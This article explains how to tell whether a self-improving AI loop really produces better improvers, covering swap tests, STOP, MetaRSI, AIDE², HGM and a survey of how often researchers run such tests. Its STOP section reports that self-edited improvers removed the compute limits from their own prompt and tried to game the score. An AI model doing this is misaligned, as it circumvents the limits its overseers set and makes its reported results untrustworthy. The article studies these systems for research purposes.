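Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. A loop that works on A early and on B later will record gains of 0.1 and then 0.8. The later improver then appears to be 0.7 better, even though every improver would have made the same gains. Comparing only rounds in which the agents had equal scores does not fix this, because A and B both score zero.

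The next table sets this explanation beside the opposite one, in which everything depends on the improver:

| Agent and improver | Gain if only the agent matters | Gain if only the improver matters | Occurs in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, earlier improver | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| A, later improver | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| B, earlier improver | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |
| B, later improver | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

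The two explanations agree on both combinations that occur and disagree on both that do not.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the agent's state, including whatever part of its history matters, fully determines the improver, so each agent is only ever paired with one improver. Any results from such a loop are then consistent with the improver having no effect, because every other improver might have produced the same outcome for each agent as its own did. The loop never tries those other pairings, so no number of further runs of the same kind can rule this out.

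This assumption is strict, and it fails if random updates sometimes give the same agent different improvers, in which case the runs contain some information about the difference. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own retained edits nearly meets the assumption. The problem can also hide real progress. Gains tend to shrink as an agent approaches the highest score it can reach, so an improver that is getting better may look as if it is getting worse.

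### The swap test

A swap test solves this problem by trying one of the missing combinations. A researcher makes two identical copies of one starting agent, has the earlier improver work on one and the later improver on the other, gives both the same budget, and audits the results. In the example, both improvers would gain 0.1 starting from A, and the apparent advantage of 0.7 would disappear.

In a swap test, the copies have to be identical except for the improver. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system in which the part that proposes changes, called the meta agent, can also be edited. In one experiment, an evolved meta agent was moved to a new setting together with the evolved agent that does the tasks. Chen and colleagues do not count this as a swap test, because either part could have caused the gain.

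The comparison between two improvers also depends on the agent they start from. Suppose an earlier improver adds 6 points to a bare harness's score and 1 point to a mature one's, while a later improver adds 5 and 3. The later improver is 1 point worse on the bare harness, 2 points better on the mature one and half a point better on average. Researchers therefore have to say whether they are comparing improvers on one particular starting agent or on the average over a stated set.

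Some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have no separate improver to swap. A researcher could still run the test by having the first and last agents implement the same feature requests in a third agent's code.

A more common experiment runs the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout. *Hyperagents* includes such a baseline, and so does the study of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the full system beat the version with a fixed improver. This comparison tests whether letting the improver change gives better results, but not whether the later improver is better than the earlier one, because after a few rounds the two loops are working on different agents.

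The two tests can disagree. An improver might get better for ten rounds and then deteriorate until it is worse than the original. Its loop could still finish ahead because of the early lead, while a swap test would show that the final improver is worse. Alternatively, the later improver might be better, but both loops could finish level because they ran long enough to reach the benchmark's practical ceiling.

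### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an early version of the swap test. Their improver is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some other program and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is a program too, it can be given its own code to improve. The score of an improver I is the average result it achieves on a set D of tasks:

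û(I) = average over D of u(I(u, s, L))

Here, s is a starting solution to a task, u measures how good a solution is, and L is the language model. In each round, the current improver searches for a version of itself with a higher û. The model's weights stay fixed.

Zelikman and colleagues' main task was to find a hidden rule in strings of ten bits. Each string's label shows whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. They tested the improver from each round on the same starting solution, using 50 new instances of the problem. Average results over five runs rose during the first three rounds with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The result of a swap test therefore applies only to the language model used, and models have changed a great deal since 2023.

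Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, and tried it on five other tasks without further changes:

| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing grids of strings | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
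| Hidden rule without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five, although by only 1.5 points on one. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had written a better program for improving other programs. It is weaker evidence of recursion because, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver that does better on such tasks may not be better at improving itself.

Budgets are also harder to keep equal when an improver can edit its own instructions. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on computation into the improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them and tried to game the score. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

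### MetaRSI

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change a model's training data, harness or weights. A higher-level agent chooses the order of these changes and rewrites the policy each part of the system uses to propose them. Another level revises how that agent chooses the order. The same model plays every role, so the gains cannot come from a stronger model as a teacher.

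Chen and colleagues count one experiment as a proper swap test. It started with two copies of the same released system. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to the other, with the same budget and sealed data.

A claim that an agent has become a better improver needs this kind of evidence. The 2.3-point advantage is small enough that the comparison needs repeated runs. If final scores vary by 1.5 points between repeats, as an unchanged agent's typically did on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between one run of each improver has a standard error of 2.1 points. The test also used only one starting system, and the updated improver's advantage might be larger or smaller on another.

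### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the rewrite if the research agent's average score on hidden evaluations goes up.

The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that people had developed over two years. On four benchmarks not used in the search, the final agent matched or beat that human-designed agent. But the human-designed agent wrote all the rewrites and did not change during the run, so the run is evidence only that the process produced a better agent.

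The researchers tested the improver separately, in what they call an ignition test. They started two sets of runs from the research agent that the loop had accepted at step 47. A copy of that agent wrote the rewrites in one set, and the human-designed agent wrote them in the other. Each set had three runs of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-designed one, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

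The final scores may be a poor way to compare these improvers. The main run also ended at 0.778, so 0.78 may be close to the most that this kind of search can reach on these tasks. Speed might be more informative. The average with the evolved agent came near its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed agent. But three runs of each are too few to establish a difference in speed. In a new test, the researchers would also have to choose speed as the measure in advance, rather than after seeing which measure favoured their agent.

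Chance enters this experiment in both loops, so it takes many runs to compare the improvers. By the same calculation as for comparing two agents, the number of complete runs that each improver needs is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the improvers. If the two are equal, each improver needs about 16 runs. At roughly four days for 50 steps, 32 runs would take 128 days one after another, or a great deal of computing power at once. The final agents would also need an audit on outside benchmarks, because the scores in the ignition test are the same ones that the loop used to choose its rewrites.

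### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

A loop without the resources to run swap tests still has to select which agents to develop further. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* favours agents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) is based on evidence against this assumption. Its designers found that an agent's score can diverge from its descendants' scores. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between benchmark performance and potential for self-improvement.

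HGM therefore judges an agent by the combined results of its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is called clade metaproductivity. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes HGM as choosing the next agent by its clade's performance.

Suppose that two agents have three children each, and that every agent has attempted 60 tasks:

| | First agent | Second agent |
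|---|---|---|
| Own score | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Three children together | 72 of 180 (40%) | 102 of 180 (57%) |
| Whole clade | 102 of 240 (42.5%) | 126 of 240 (52.5%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula uses only an agent's own score and its number of children, so it would choose the first agent almost twice as often as the second. HGM would favour the second. For each agent, it draws a random value from the range of success rates that the clade's results make plausible, then develops the agent with the highest value. A clade with few results has a wide range, so its agent is still chosen occasionally. With the numbers in the table, the second agent would get the higher value more than 98% of the time.

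HGM's theoretical justification is that, under certain assumptions, a machine that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But a real loop has to estimate this measure from a limited number of descendants, and a new agent has none.

An agent can have a high clade score without being a better improver in the sense of the swap test. Children inherit their parent's code, so they may do well because the parent edited skilfully or because its code was easy to build on. A search can use the score without separating these causes, since either makes the agent worth developing. Separating them requires comparing agents that start from the same code.

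### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues measured how common each kind of evidence is. They searched the preprint server arXiv for records posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 records, 106 of them posted since the beginning of September. They then removed surveys, pure theory, position papers and studies that did not run a loop of their own. Of the 114 studies left, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

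An AI assistant read the full texts and proposed values for 30 items per study, citing the passage that supported each one. To check its work, a person coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader, who did not know which answer came from whom, sided with the person 174 times and with the assistant 3 times. The assistant was therefore wrong on at least 19% of the 900 items.

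Chen and colleagues corrected the sampled studies, clarified their rules and had the affected items recoded in all the others. Nobody checked most of those other codes individually. The comparisons between improvers are more reliable, because an independent coder assessed all the relevant studies. These are the results for the 90 studies:

| Evidence | Studies it applies to | Studies that report it |
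|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Audits across rounds, if the study claims that gains accumulate | 45 | 27 (60%) |
| Two or more audited runs of the whole loop | 90 | 20 (22%) |
| Swap test with equal budgets, if the study claims a better improver | 26 | 4 (15%) |

Of the 90 studies, humans checked 22. Among those, 14% audited repeated runs and 45% used held-out tasks, so repeated runs are rarer than held-out tasks by either count.

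Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 made some comparison. Of these, 4 ran a proper swap test, 3 used the same starting point without stating that the budgets were equal, 7 compared a changing improver with a fixed one, and 9 compared something else, such as a changing judge with a fixed one. The new method came out ahead in 22 of the 23 comparisons. Either these methods usually work, or researchers seldom publish a comparison that their method loses.

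The 4 swap tests include STOP and MetaRSI. In Sivia, a learned updater beat the original one when both revised the same skill. In MASS, a later version of the model optimised workflows for the same tasks better than the first version did. The fair starting point in MASS is not enough to show a better improver, because the gains did not show up in executable tests. AIDE² is not among the 4 because it does not claim a better improver.

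### What the missing tests mean

These counts describe what researchers have reported, so they are not a failure rate. Some researchers may have run experiments that they left out of their papers. Chen and colleagues record a missing control as absent, not as failed, and state that their study does not establish that current loops fail to improve systems. Of the 90 studies, 64 do not claim a better improver, so they do not need a swap test.

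Cost explains part of the gap. One run of the loop may involve training several models or making thousands of attempts at tasks, and 66 of the 90 studies report a single run or do not say how many there were. The lack of swap tests has more to do with how the studies were designed. Many of the researchers who compared a changing improver with a fixed one had already paid for two full runs, but repeating those runs could not show whether the agent had become better at improving.

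Three of the four direct tests favoured the later improver, and STOP's result depended on the model, so the tests do not suggest that improvers generally fail to improve. But four studies are a very small sample, and they may have been published because their results were good.

The search also covers only studies that use a particular phrase, so Chen and colleagues looked at 20 well-known works on self-improvement selected by a separate survey. They found a similar pattern. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had a swap test.

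Without a swap test, it is reasonable to treat the claim about the improver as unsettled. Researchers who cannot run one can still claim that the final agent is better if they have audited it. Chen and colleagues ask researchers who could run the loop only once to limit the claim to that run.
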